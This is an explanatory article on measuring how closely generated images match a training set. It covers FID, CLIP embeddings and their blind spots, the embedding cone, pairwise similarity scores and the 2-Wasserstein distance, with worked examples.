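# Measuring how closely generated images match a training set with CLIP embeddings and the 2-Wasserstein distance

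## Why generated images are compared with a training set, and why through embeddings

An image generator is a program that learns from a collection of pictures, its training set, and produces new pictures of the same kind. In *Image Generation Models*, Shirvani (2026) describes the goal as new images that look realistic and diverse while preserving the high-level structure of the originals. Since 2014 researchers have built several families of generator, including two that recur below. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train an image-making network against a second network that learns to tell its output from real pictures. Diffusion models turn random noise into an image step by step.

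A person can judge a single image by looking at it, but a generator can produce a hundred thousand, and an evaluation of the generator has to cover all of them. The measurements described here therefore compare a large set of generated images with the training set as a whole. Usually, a neural network first converts every image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a formula then measures how far apart the two sets of embeddings are. The best-known measure of this kind, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), uses embeddings from Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. A newer variant uses embeddings from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions. In both cases, a lower score means a closer match.

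### Fidelity, diversity and memorisation

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) distinguish three properties of image generators in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. Fidelity is how realistic the individual generated images are. Diversity is how much of the real images' variety the generated images cover. Memorisation is producing copies or near-copies of training images. A good generator has high fidelity, high diversity and little memorisation, but a generator can fail on any one of these while doing well on the other two.

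Blurring face photographs that the generator never saw produces a set that fails only in fidelity. The set still contains as many different people as before and copies nothing from the training set, but nobody would accept the pictures as ordinary photographs. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, where they tested it on images damaged in this way. They applied blur, noise, black rectangles and swirls of increasing strength to images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and FID rose steadily with the damage.

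One of the diffusion models that Stein and colleagues examined, DiT, generates images of a requested category. A setting called guidance controls how strongly it holds to that category. When guidance was 4 instead of 1.5, people mistook more of the images for real ones, but the images within each category became more alike. Copying does not explain this loss of diversity, since they found close reconstructions of training images in fewer than 0.5% of DiT's outputs. The extreme case of lost diversity is collapse, in which a GAN produces the same image whatever random input it receives.

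*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) illustrates memorisation with a hypothetical lookup table that stores training images and returns one at random. Its pictures are entirely convincing, and if it stores the whole set, they have all the variety of the original, but none of them are new. Stein and colleagues found some exact copies of training images in the output of most of the real generators they tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs.

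Copying also improves the scores for the other two properties, fidelity and diversity. *M3-Score* (2026) proposes scoring the three separately for medical scans. In one of its experiments, replacing half of a generated set with barely altered real scans shrank the measured gap in fidelity from 0.073 to 0.017 and raised coverage, a measure of diversity, from 0.384 to 0.982. A single score that blends fidelity and diversity would have improved substantially.

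### The reference set and the held-out set

Generated images are compared with a reference set of real images, most often the training set itself. Heusel and colleagues passed all the training images through Inception-v3 and compared them with 50,000 generated ones. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, still called comparison with the training set standard practice, and drew 50,000 images at random from each set. The training set is what the generator is supposed to match, and it is already available. It is also usually much larger than any set of real images kept aside, which matters because the statistics need many images to become stable. Using the training set also makes new scores comparable with published ones that follow the same convention.

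Comparing generated images with the training set rewards a generator for copying that set. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, a November 2026 paper, still computes FID against the full training set of 4,096 portraits, but treats the result as secondary for this reason. The effect can be large. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) compares two diffusion models from the same series of experiments on CIFAR-10. The one trained on 710 images copied heavily, with a memorisation ratio of 0.607, and got an FID of 30.6. The one trained on 2,900 images hardly copied at all (0.001) and got 89.2. The second model's new images were less sharp than the first model's copies, so part of the gap reflects a real difference in fidelity, but a reader who saw only the two FIDs would judge the copying model better.

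A held-out set, which contains real images from the same source that were not used to train the generator, avoids the most direct form of this problem. The generator can no longer gain by reproducing the images it is compared with. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), for instance, measures FID against 50,000 test images from CelebA. The lookup table would still do well, because training and held-out images come from the same source and are similar as collections, so detecting copies takes a separate test.

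Held-out images also help interpret the distance, since a value of 5 or 50 means little by itself. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher et al., 2024) compares the distance between generated and real samples with the distance between two sets of real samples. This real-against-real baseline is roughly what a perfect generator would score.

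### From pixels to embeddings

A digital image is a list of numbers, one brightness value for each colour at each pixel. One can therefore compute a distance between two images without a neural network, by subtracting them pixel by pixel, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. But this distance depends on position and brightness and barely reflects what the images show.

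If a row of eight pixels alternates between black (0) and white (1), shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1. The Euclidean distance between the original and shifted rows is √8, or about 2.83. A row of uniform grey (0.5) differs from the original by only 0.5 at each pixel, so its distance is √(8 × 0.25), or about 1.41. By this measure, the grey row is half as far from the original stripes as the shifted stripes are, even though it has no stripes.

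Pixel distance can also be misleading for photographs. Theis and colleagues cut a 28-by-28-pixel window from each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, shifted it diagonally one pixel at a time, and found the nearest original after each shift. In their examples, a barely visible shift of two pixels was enough to make a different photograph the nearest. Conversely, Zhang, Isola and colleagues point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) that blurring changes an image a great deal to a human viewer but rather little in pixel distance.

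These errors add up when one compares whole collections. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) measures the distance between two batches by pairing off their images according to pixel distance. By this measure, a batch that repeated one blurry average face was closer to a batch of real CelebA portraits than a second batch of real portraits was. Small batches explain part of this, since the same thing happens with samples from a simple bell-shaped distribution once it has more than about 15 dimensions. But generators trained with a version of the distance that needs far fewer samples still produced blurry, repetitive faces, which suggests that comparing pixels is also a cause.

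Images are compared through embeddings rather than pixel by pixel. A network that classifies photographs has to give the same answer for a dog whether it stands slightly to the left or right, and whether its coat is white or black. Its embeddings, the lists of numbers inside the network, therefore come to depend more on what the picture shows than on the value of any one pixel, particularly near the end of the network. Inception-v3 yields 2,048 numbers per image at the layer that FID uses.

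The best early evidence that such numbers track human perception comes from Zhang and colleagues, who collected 484,000 human judgements. In the main task, people saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it and chose the version closer to the original. Distances computed from neural networks' internal activations matched these choices far better than pixel distance or older hand-made formulas. This held for networks trained with or without image labels, but an untrained network with random weights did much worse.

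This evidence applies only partly to FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues note that the feature spaces known to match perception have around six million dimensions, partly because they record where in the image each feature occurs. FID uses only 2,048 numbers, which are averaged over the whole image and so discard position. Any embedding loses information, so two collections of different images can have identical embeddings.

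### The encoder and the distance

Once each image is a vector, or list of numbers, the two collections become two clouds of points. The mean and covariance summarise each cloud. The mean is the cloud's centre, found by averaging each number over all the images. The covariance describes the cloud's spread. It is a square table that records how much each number varies from image to image and whether each pair of numbers tends to rise and fall together.

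Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and each collection only two images. Collection A is (1, 1) and (3, 3), collection B is (1, 3) and (3, 1), and collection C is (2, 2) twice. All three have the mean (2, 2). In A and B, each number has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, but the two numbers rise together in A, giving a covariance of +1, while one rises as the other falls in B, giving a covariance of −1. In C, the variances and covariance are all zero. A generator that always produces the same perfectly typical image is like C. Its mean can match the training set's exactly, so the difference shows up only in the covariance table, which holds the variances and covariances. For Inception-v3, the mean has 2,048 entries and the covariance table has about 4.2 million, nearly half of them duplicates.

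Comparing means and covariances is one way to measure the distance between two clouds. Another is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which works with average similarities between points. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) treats the network that makes the embeddings, the encoder, and the distance between the sets as two separate choices, and most of the measures in use fall into place on that plan:

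| Encoder | Fréchet distance (means and covariances) | MMD (average similarities) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | FID | KID |
| CLIP | FD-CLIP | CMMD |

The encoder seems to matter more than the distance. Stein and colleagues found that changing the encoder changed the ranking of the generators, whereas switching between the Fréchet distance and an MMD-type distance with the same encoder hardly did.

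### From the Inception Score to CLIP

The first widely used automatic score did not involve a reference set at all. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, wanted a substitute for human annotators, whose verdicts changed drastically once they received feedback on their mistakes. The team ran each generated image x through an Inception network and took the probabilities p(y|x) that it assigned to the labels y. A clear image should give a confident prediction, and a varied collection should spread its predictions over many labels. The Inception Score combines the two wishes:

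IS = exp( average over images of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

Here p(y) is the average prediction over the whole collection, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. With two labels, a generator scores 2 if the classifier assigns each label to half the images with full confidence. The score is 1 if the classifier confidently gives every image the same label, or if it gives both labels equal probability for every image.

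The Inception Score doesn't use real images, so a generator that repeated one convincing image per category would get the highest possible score. Heusel and colleagues designed FID in 2017 to fix this. FID replaces the labels with the embeddings the network computes just before them, and compares the mean and covariance of those embeddings with those of the training set. As the researchers damaged CelebA portraits more heavily, FID rose steadily. They also converted the Inception Score into a distance that should have risen with the damage, but it fluctuated, stayed flat or even fell.

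FID uses embeddings from the Inception network, which are biased towards ImageNet's categories. *On Self-Supervised Image Representations for GAN Evaluation* (Morozov, Voynov and Babenko, 2021) argued for encoders trained on images without labels, because their embeddings transfer better to other kinds of images and rank GANs more sensibly. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then examined the bias on face photographs. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, and they found that FID was most sensitive to regions outside the face, where the network detected objects such as seat belts and bow ties. They then selected generated faces so that their mix of ImageNet labels matched that of the real photographs. FID fell by 11%, from 5.30 to 4.70, while the Fréchet distance on CLIP embeddings fell by only 0.7%, which suggests the images had barely improved.

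CLIP served there only as a cross-check. By 2023, Stein and colleagues were calling for the field to stop using Inception-v3, after a study of 41 generators with more than 1,000 human participants. They preferred DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, to CLIP. Their maps of the image regions that affect the Fréchet distance suggest a reason. With CLIP, these regions cluster on the main objects, such as the eyes and lips of a face, whereas with DINOv2 they usually cover the structure of the whole image.

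## What a CLIP embedding records, and the distance between two images

### Learning from captions

OpenAI trained CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's vector has a higher cosine similarity with its own caption's vector than with other captions' vectors. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

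Each training step takes a batch of N image–caption pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ / τ) ]

Here xᵢ is the embedding of image i and yⱼ the embedding of caption j. Both have length 1, so their dot product xᵢ·yⱼ equals their cosine similarity. The temperature τ settled at 1/100 during CLIP's training. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption. The same formula with images and captions swapped measures how well the model matches each caption to its image, and CLIP's full loss is the average of the two.

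Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with the only other caption in the batch. Dividing by τ = 0.01 gives 30 and 25, so the correct caption gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of the wrong one, or a probability of 99.3%. Cosines of 0.80 and 0.75 would give the same probability, because the loss depends only on the difference between them.

OpenAI trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to match each image to its caption among 32,767 wrong ones. According to OpenAI's *CLIP* code page, the model classified ImageNet photographs as accurately as the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 learned from. Comparing two images requires only the image encoder.

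### One image, step by step

CLIP comes in several sizes. The image encoder in the ViT-L/14 version is a large vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of square patches, here 14 pixels wide. The standard preprocessing shrinks a picture until its shorter side measures 224 pixels, then cuts out the central square of 224 by 224. A photograph of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels shrinks to about 398 by 224, so the crop discards 44% of it, at the left and right edges. The preprocessing then rescales each colour channel by subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation, both computed from CLIP's training images.

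The encoder divides the square into 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 brightness values, which a matrix multiplication turns into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder adds to this vector another that marks the patch's position, and puts one extra vector, not tied to any patch, at the front of the sequence. The sequence passes through 24 transformer layers. In each layer, every vector takes in a weighted mixture of all the others, and a small network transforms the result. By the last layer, the extra vector contains information from the whole picture.

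Another matrix multiplication, the projection, reduces the extra vector to 768 numbers in the space that images share with captions. Dividing these numbers by the length of the vector they form gives a vector of length 1. The final vector has 768 numbers, down from the 150,528 brightness values of the cropped square.

Not all software divides the vector by its length. OpenAI's function for encoding an image returns the undivided vector. The code page's example of matching images with labels then does the division, but its example of training a classifier on CLIP embeddings does not. Two programs that use CLIP embeddings can therefore work with different vectors. The division changes distances but not cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (2, 0) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1 either way, but the distance between them is 1 before the division and 0 after it.

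### Choices that change the embedding

The smaller ViT-B/32 has 12 layers, divides the same square into 49 patches of 32 pixels a side, and outputs 512 numbers. Different CLIP models do not share a coordinate system, so distances measured with one cannot be compared with distances measured with another. Stein and colleagues tried CLIP models of several sizes, trained on different collections, and found that Fréchet distances from the B/32 and B/16 models tracked human judgements of ImageNet generators much less closely than those from L/14 and the still larger G/14. Embedding 50,000 images on one graphics card took about 15 minutes with an L/14 network and 85 minutes with a G/14 network. The team chose an L/14 model trained on DataComp-1B, a public collection of image–caption pairs, because its Fréchet distances agreed closely with those of the G/14 model and took much less time to compute.

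ViT-L/14 also exists in a higher-resolution version that takes 336-pixel squares and divides them into more patches, 576 in total. This helps only if the original image contains detail that shrinking to 224 pixels would destroy, and a 256-pixel generated image contains very little such detail.

What an embedding records also depends on the layer it comes from, although most evaluations use the final output. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) separated the activations of several CLIP layers into concepts and found mainly colours and simple patterns in the early layers, objects in the middle layers, and whole scenes in the late layers. The final output also differs from the outputs for individual patches. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) found that the patches covering the object a text refers to tend to have low similarity to that text, and that two of CLIP's successors show the same pattern. The patch outputs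 are therefore not a simple guide to which part of an image the embedding describes.

The resizing method determines which pixels reach the encoder. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, offers three ways to make a picture square. According to its *preprocess cfg* page, the default fits the shortest edge to the target size. Fitting the longest edge instead keeps the whole picture and pads the rest, so bars would fill 44% of the square for the 1,920-by-1,080 photograph. Squashing the photograph also keeps everything, but stretches objects to 1.8 times their correct height relative to their width. Even a square picture can lose its edges if it is cropped after resizing. A custom pipeline on OpenCLIP's *image preprocessing* page resizes to 256 pixels and then crops to 224, which removes 23% of a square image. According to the same page, normalising colours with the wrong values significantly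 degrades the model.

No setting suits every purpose, but the generated and reference images need the same one. If the generated images are square and the reference photographs are wide, cropping removes the surroundings only from the photographs, and part of the measured distance then comes from the cropping.

### Distance and cosine are the same measurement

For two vectors a and b, multiplying out the squared distance gives

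‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b

If both have length 1, the first two terms equal 1 and the dot product is the cosine, so

squared distance = 2 − 2 × cosine

The vectors (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866) are 60° apart and have a cosine of 0.5. Their difference is (0.5, −0.866), whose squared length is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which matches the formula. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.10, and a cosine of 0.6 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.80. When the vectors have length 1, ranking images by cosine or by distance gives the same order, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

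### Whether image-to-image distances mean anything

CLIP's loss compares images with captions, never with other images. *Cross the Gap* (2025) argues that the distances between images are therefore unreliable. For example, suppose in two dimensions that a caption lies at 0° and two images each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it. Each image lies at either +60° or −60°, so the two images may coincide or be 120° apart, and the loss for this caption is the same either way.

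Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that an image has to fit many captions at once. In the example, a second caption at 90° distinguishes the two images, since its cosine is 0.87 with the image at +60° and −0.87 with the one at −60°. In 768 dimensions, an image's similarities to 768 linearly independent captions determine its embedding, so such similarities also determine the distances between images. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the image–caption similarities are already correct, while training only pushes them towards the right order. Errors in these similarities would carry over to the distances between images.

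Herzog and Wang's experiment is more persuasive. On a simple collection of cat and dog photographs, they used image-to-image similarity to search for images of the same animal. CLIP scored 87.1 out of 100 for retrieval, against 99.3 when the search started from a caption. Earlier work had attributed such a gap to a defect in CLIP's training. But DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which learned from images alone, scored only 81.8 and 84.3 on the same search. Herzog and Wang attribute the gap to the ambiguity of the task. Photographs of a cat and a dog on the same sofa, in the same light, are similar in many ways, and there is no way to tell from an image alone that only the animal matters.

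That ambiguity is a problem when the goal is to find all the cats, but it matters less for judging a generator, because the generated images should match the training set in background and style too. The lack of an image-to-image term in the loss is therefore a weak reason to reject CLIP distances. A more serious concern is which features of an image the encoder learned to record from the captions.

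### What captions leave out

A caption such as "two dogs on a beach" names the main objects and the setting but rarely mentions the texture of the sand, the direction the dogs face or the pattern of the clouds. Random batches further reduce the need to record detail. Among 32,767 randomly chosen wrong captions, few if any describe dogs on a beach, and fewer still describe three dogs on a beach. An encoder that records "dogs, beach" can pick the right caption almost every time, so the loss does little to make it record the number of dogs.

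*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measured the effect by changing one detail in human-written captions and comparing how similar the original and altered captions were to the image. With OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the original caption scored higher 95.5% of the time when the change was to an object, 82.7% for a colour and 66.5% for a number, where guessing would give 50%. On average, the original's similarity was higher by 0.037 for objects but only 0.004 for numbers. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) found a similar imbalance in classification, where the category name outweighed descriptions of particular details.

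Stein and colleagues made heatmaps in 2023 that fit this account, with CLIP's highlighted regions clustered on the main objects. To make each one, they precomputed the embeddings of 50,000 real images and 49,999 others, added one image of interest to the second set, and traced the distance between the sets back through the network to the regions of that image that influenced it most. They presume that captions cause the clustering, because captions seldom describe texture or finer detail.

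DINOv2's heatmaps covered more of the picture than CLIP's, but the two sets are not quite comparable. According to the paper's list of layers, the CLIP maps came from the twelfth transformer block and the DINOv2 maps from the last. An L/14 network has 24 blocks, so the CLIP maps show the middle of the encoder, where *VisualScratchpad* found concepts for objects. A map from CLIP's last block might have been less concentrated.

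Stein and colleagues also compared the encoders without using heatmaps. For each ImageNet category, they measured how varied its images were according to each encoder and the raw pixels. Among the vision transformers, CLIP's ranking of categories by variety agreed least with the pixel ranking and most with Inception-v3's. This suggests that CLIP and Inception-v3 both organise images mainly by object.

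### Different images, nearly equal embeddings

If an encoder drops some details, some pairs of images should differ visibly in those details and still have almost the same embedding. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for such "CLIP-blind pairs" in ImageNet and in LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images. It selected pairs with a cosine above 0.95 in CLIP ViT-L/14 but below 0.6 in DINOv2, which correspond to squared distances below 0.10 and above 0.80. People correctly answered 95.7% of 300 simple questions about 150 of the pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right, so the differences are easy to see.

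The pairs prove that CLIP can give visibly different images nearly identical embeddings. They don't show how often this happens, because the search kept only the pairs that met the criterion, out of the enormous number possible in two collections of that size.

The researchers grouped the overlooked differences into nine kinds and built a test with 15 pairs of each. A model gets credit for a pair only if it matches both images to the right captions, which guessing would achieve about a quarter of the time. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of several models matched, for four of the nine kinds and averaged over all nine. SigLIP replaces CLIP's loss with a separate yes-or-no judgement for each image-caption pair, MetaCLIP and DFN use better-chosen training data, and EVA02 is a much larger CLIP with about five billion parameters.

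| Model | Orientation | Counting | Colour | Written text | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 19.3 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 53.3 | 13.3 | 25.2 |
| EVA02 bigE/14+ | 13.3 | 26.7 | 66.7 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| SigLIP SO/14 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 20.0 | 37.8 |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 66.7 | 13.3 | 39.3 |

More data and bigger networks helped with colour and the state of objects, but much less with the other seven kinds of pair. Higher resolution barely helped. CLIP's score rose from 19.3% to 20.0% when the input grew from 224 to 336 pixels, while DFN's fell from 39.3% to 34.8%. With 15 pairs of each kind, one pair is worth 6.7 points, so small differences in the score for that kind are not meaningful. The pairs were found by searching for failures of ViT-L/14, which makes the test hardest for that model by design. Some of its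 successors' lead may come from having different weaknesses rather than fewer.

Retraining can recover part of the lost detail. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes fine-tuning the image encoder with a generator that produces images from CLIP embeddings, and the fine-tuned models scored higher than the originals on the blind-pair test at every size tried. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports a substantial improvement from training on long captions and on pairs of images that differ by a specific edit. Its rerun of the original ViT-L/14 gave 18.5%, close to the first result.

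The tests do not always agree. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* reports that a SigLIP model picked the true caption over one with the wrong object only 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing. SigLIP 2 did better but still trailed CLIP. The paper attributes the result to SigLIP's loss, which scores each caption separately instead of against the others. But SigLIP models classify photographs very well, which requires telling objects apart, so the low figure may have more to do with the test than the embeddings.

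Evaluations of generators mostly use the original CLIP or OpenCLIP models, so the blind spots of these models affect the results. A generator that garbles lettering or draws six fingers on a hand could produce images whose embeddings are very close to those of real photographs.

### Why unrelated images score well above zero

Liang and colleagues used a CLIP vision transformer to embed 5,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and compared every pair. The average cosine was 0.47, and even the least similar pair had 0.05. By comparison, two vectors pointing in random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of 0. The embeddings of the photographs all lie in a narrow cone around a common direction.

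Most of these photographs have nothing particular in common, so the cone must come from the encoder. Liang and colleagues found even higher cosines in untrained networks with random weights, averaging 0.99 for a ResNet. Random noise in place of photographs also produced a cone. They traced the effect to the non-linear functions between layers, since networks without these functions showed hardly any cone. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the opposite vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose cosine is −1, into (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0. Liang and colleagues proved that a random layer followed by ReLU raises the cosine between two vectors with high probability, unless they already point in almost the same direction.

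Training does not remove the cone, partly because the loss depends only on differences between image–caption similarities. If all images share one component and all captions share another, the two components together shift every similarity by the same amount and leave the loss unchanged. The captions form a separate cone. In CLIP, the centres of the two cones are 0.82 apart, and Liang and colleagues found that moving them closer together increased the loss at CLIP's low temperature.

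Researchers still disagree about how much the starting weights contribute to the gap between images and captions. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews later experiments, one of which found that neither the starting weights nor differences between the two kinds of data explain the gap. The paper concludes that the mechanism is not yet fully explained.

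Because CLIP embeddings lie in a cone, two unrelated photographs have a cosine similarity of about 0.47, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that two images are 60% alike. The typical squared distance between unrelated images is 1.06, compared with 2 for random directions. A score therefore needs a comparison value from the same CLIP model, such as the average score between pairs of unrelated real images.

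### Turning single distances into a score

There are three simple ways to turn image-to-image similarities into one number for a whole set of outputs. They differ in which pairs of images they compare.

When each generated image has its own target, one can compare each image with its target and average the results. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, used this method to study how people adjust to better image generators. They asked 1,893 participants to reproduce one of 15 target images by writing prompts for OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3. Because the same prompt gives a different picture each time, they generated ten images per prompt and averaged the CLIP cosines between those images and the target. About half of the improvement from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 came from the better generator and half from participants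 changing their prompts.

Jahani and colleagues then repeated every analysis with DreamSim, a similarity measure tuned to match human judgements of which images look alike. The two measures were highly correlated, and the findings held. This is reassuring, but the check is not fully independent, because two of the three networks that DreamSim combines are fine-tuned CLIP models.

In one study of image editing, CLIP similarity and human viewers favoured different methods. In *Pro-DG*, Plocharski, Swidzinski and Musialski (2025) rearranged the windows and floors in photographs of building façades and measured one minus the CLIP cosine between each original and its edited version, so lower values mean greater similarity. Their method averaged 0.118 on 50 façades. A baseline that pasted the original windows and doors into new positions and filled the gaps with Adobe's software did better, at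 0.094. They attribute this to CLIP favouring copied objects. In their user study, which had 105 participants in all, people found that the new method preserved the original's look better than the baseline did. A distance based on texture and colour features from another network also favoured the new method, by 0.1185 to 0.124. The differences between the methods on both distances are small compared with the variation between façades.

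A generator that makes new faces or landscapes has no target image to compare each output with. The simplest alternative is to compare every output with every reference image and average the results. Researchers often do this in personalised generation, where a generator learns a specific subject, such as someone's dog, from a handful of photographs. The score, usually called CLIP-I, is the average cosine between the CLIP embeddings of the generated images and those of the photographs.

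For vectors of length 1, this average has a simple form. If x̄ is the mean of the output embeddings and r̄ the mean of the reference embeddings, then

average cosine over all pairs = x̄ · r̄

The score depends only on the two means, not on how the embeddings spread around them. A generator would get the highest possible score by repeating one image whose embedding points in the direction of r̄. The 5,000 photographs in the experiment by Liang and colleagues have an average cosine of 0.47 with one another, so their mean has a length of √0.47, or about 0.69. A generator that repeated such an image would score 0.69, compared with 0.47 for a second set of real photographs.

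The nearest-neighbour score compares each output only with the most similar reference image, so it does not penalise outputs for differing from the rest of the reference set. Very small distances can reveal copies of training images. But the score does not detect reference images that no output resembles.

Suppose three reference images have embeddings on a circle of radius 1, at 0°, 60° and 120°, and a generator produces three outputs. If the outputs copy the reference set exactly, then of the nine output–reference pairs, three have a cosine of 1, four have 0.5 and two have −0.5, so the average is 4/9, or about 0.444. If all three outputs lie at 60° instead, each has cosines of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 with the reference images. The average is then about 0.667, which is 50% higher even though two of the three image types are missing.

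The table also includes a case where the outputs lie at 0°, 60° and 60°, so only the image type at 120° is missing. The last two columns give the average squared distance to the nearest neighbour, first from each output to the reference set and then from each reference image to the outputs.

| Outputs | Average cosine, all pairs (higher is better) | Output to nearest reference (lower is better) | Reference to nearest output (lower is better) |
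|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 60°, 120° | 0.444 | 0 | 0 |
| 0°, 60°, 60° | 0.556 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 60°, 60°, 60° | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |

The average over all pairs ranks the three sets in exactly the wrong order. The distance from outputs to references is zero in every row, so it does not distinguish a full set from a collapsed one. The distance from references to outputs reveals the missing types, but it would not detect a fourth output at 240°, far from every reference image, because each reference image would still have a close match.

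Averaging the cosines over matched pairs would avoid both mistakes if the right matches were known. With the outputs listed in the same order as the references, the exact copy scores 1, the set with one missing type scores 0.833 and the collapsed set scores 0.667. But a generator's outputs come in no particular order. If the exact copy is listed as 60°, 120°, 0°, the cosines are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and its score falls to 0.167. A useful score for whole sets has to be computed from the best matching, using every reference image and every output.

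## The 2-Wasserstein distance between two sets of embeddings

The 2-Wasserstein distance (W2) compares two sets by finding the matching between their points with the smallest total squared distance. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, trace the idea to the French mathematician Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781 how to move a mass of earth from one place to another with the least work. Here the generated embeddings are the earth, the reference embeddings are the holes to fill, and the work is the squared distance.

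### Transport plans

Suppose there are n generated embeddings x₁, …, xₙ and m reference embeddings y₁, …, yₘ. Each generated embedding holds an equal share, 1/n, of a total mass of 1, and each reference embedding has room for 1/m. A transport plan is a table with n rows and m columns, in which the entry πᵢⱼ is the mass that goes from xᵢ to yⱼ. No entry is negative. Each row adds up to 1/n, so every output sends out its whole share, and each column adds up to 1/m, so every reference image receives exactly what it has room for. The distance comes from the cheapest plan:

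W2² = min over plans π of Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²

W2 is the square root of this number.

If the two sets have the same size, the cheapest plan can always be a one-to-one matching, and the formula becomes

W2² = min over matchings σ of (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y_σ(i)‖²

Here y_σ(i) is the partner of xᵢ. Splitting an image's mass cannot lower the transport cost, because any plan that splits mass between equal-sized sets is a weighted average of one-to-one matchings. The plan's cost is the same weighted average of the matchings' costs, so at least one matching has a cost no higher than the plan's.

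In the earlier example, three reference images have embeddings on a circle of radius 1, at 0°, 60° and 120°. Points 60° apart have a squared distance of 1. If the outputs copy the reference set, in any order, each output matches its original and W2² = 0. If the outputs lie at 0°, 60° and 60°, two of them match exactly and the third is matched to the reference at 120°, a squared distance of 1, so W2² = 1/3. If all three outputs lie at 60°, one matches exactly and the other two are each matched to a reference 60° away, so W2² = 2/3.

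A fourth output at 240° makes the sets unequal in size, so the plan has to split mass. The outputs at 0°, 60° and 120° each send their mass of 1/4 to the original at the same angle, which needs another 1/12 to reach 1/3. The output at 240° sends 1/12 to each original, at squared distances of 3, 4 and 3, so W2² = (3 + 4 + 3)/12, or about 0.833.

Squaring the distances makes W2 sensitive to a minority of bad outputs. For example, 100 matched pairs might all lie 0.1 apart, or 90 might coincide and 10 lie 1 apart. The 1-Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance (W1) averages the distances without squaring them, so it is 0.1 in both cases. W2² is 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

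### What the distance adds to pairwise scores

The simpler scores from the previous section correspond to the same minimisation with rules added or removed. Spreading every output's mass evenly over all the reference images is a valid plan and gives the average squared distance over all pairs, so W2² can't exceed that average. Dropping the rule about columns lets every output go to its nearest reference image, and dropping the one about rows lets every reference image draw from its nearest output. Removing a rule can't raise the minimum, so W2² is at least as large as either nearest-neighbour average. The table shows these limits for the example.

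| Outputs | Larger of the two nearest-neighbour averages | W2² | Average squared distance, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 60°, 120° | 0 | 0 | 1.111 |
| 0°, 60°, 60° | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.889 |
| 60°, 60°, 60° | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0°, 60°, 120°, 240° | 0.750 | 0.833 | 1.667 |

The all-pairs average still ranks the collapsed set best. W2² ranks the exact copy first and penalises both missing types and stray outputs, which would otherwise take two separate nearest-neighbour scores. However, W2² alone doesn't show which of the two faults a generator has. The transport plan can help, since the matches that add most to W2² are pairs of images that a person can look at.

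For embeddings of length 1, the cosine formula from the previous section gives

average cosine of matched pairs = 1 − W2²/2

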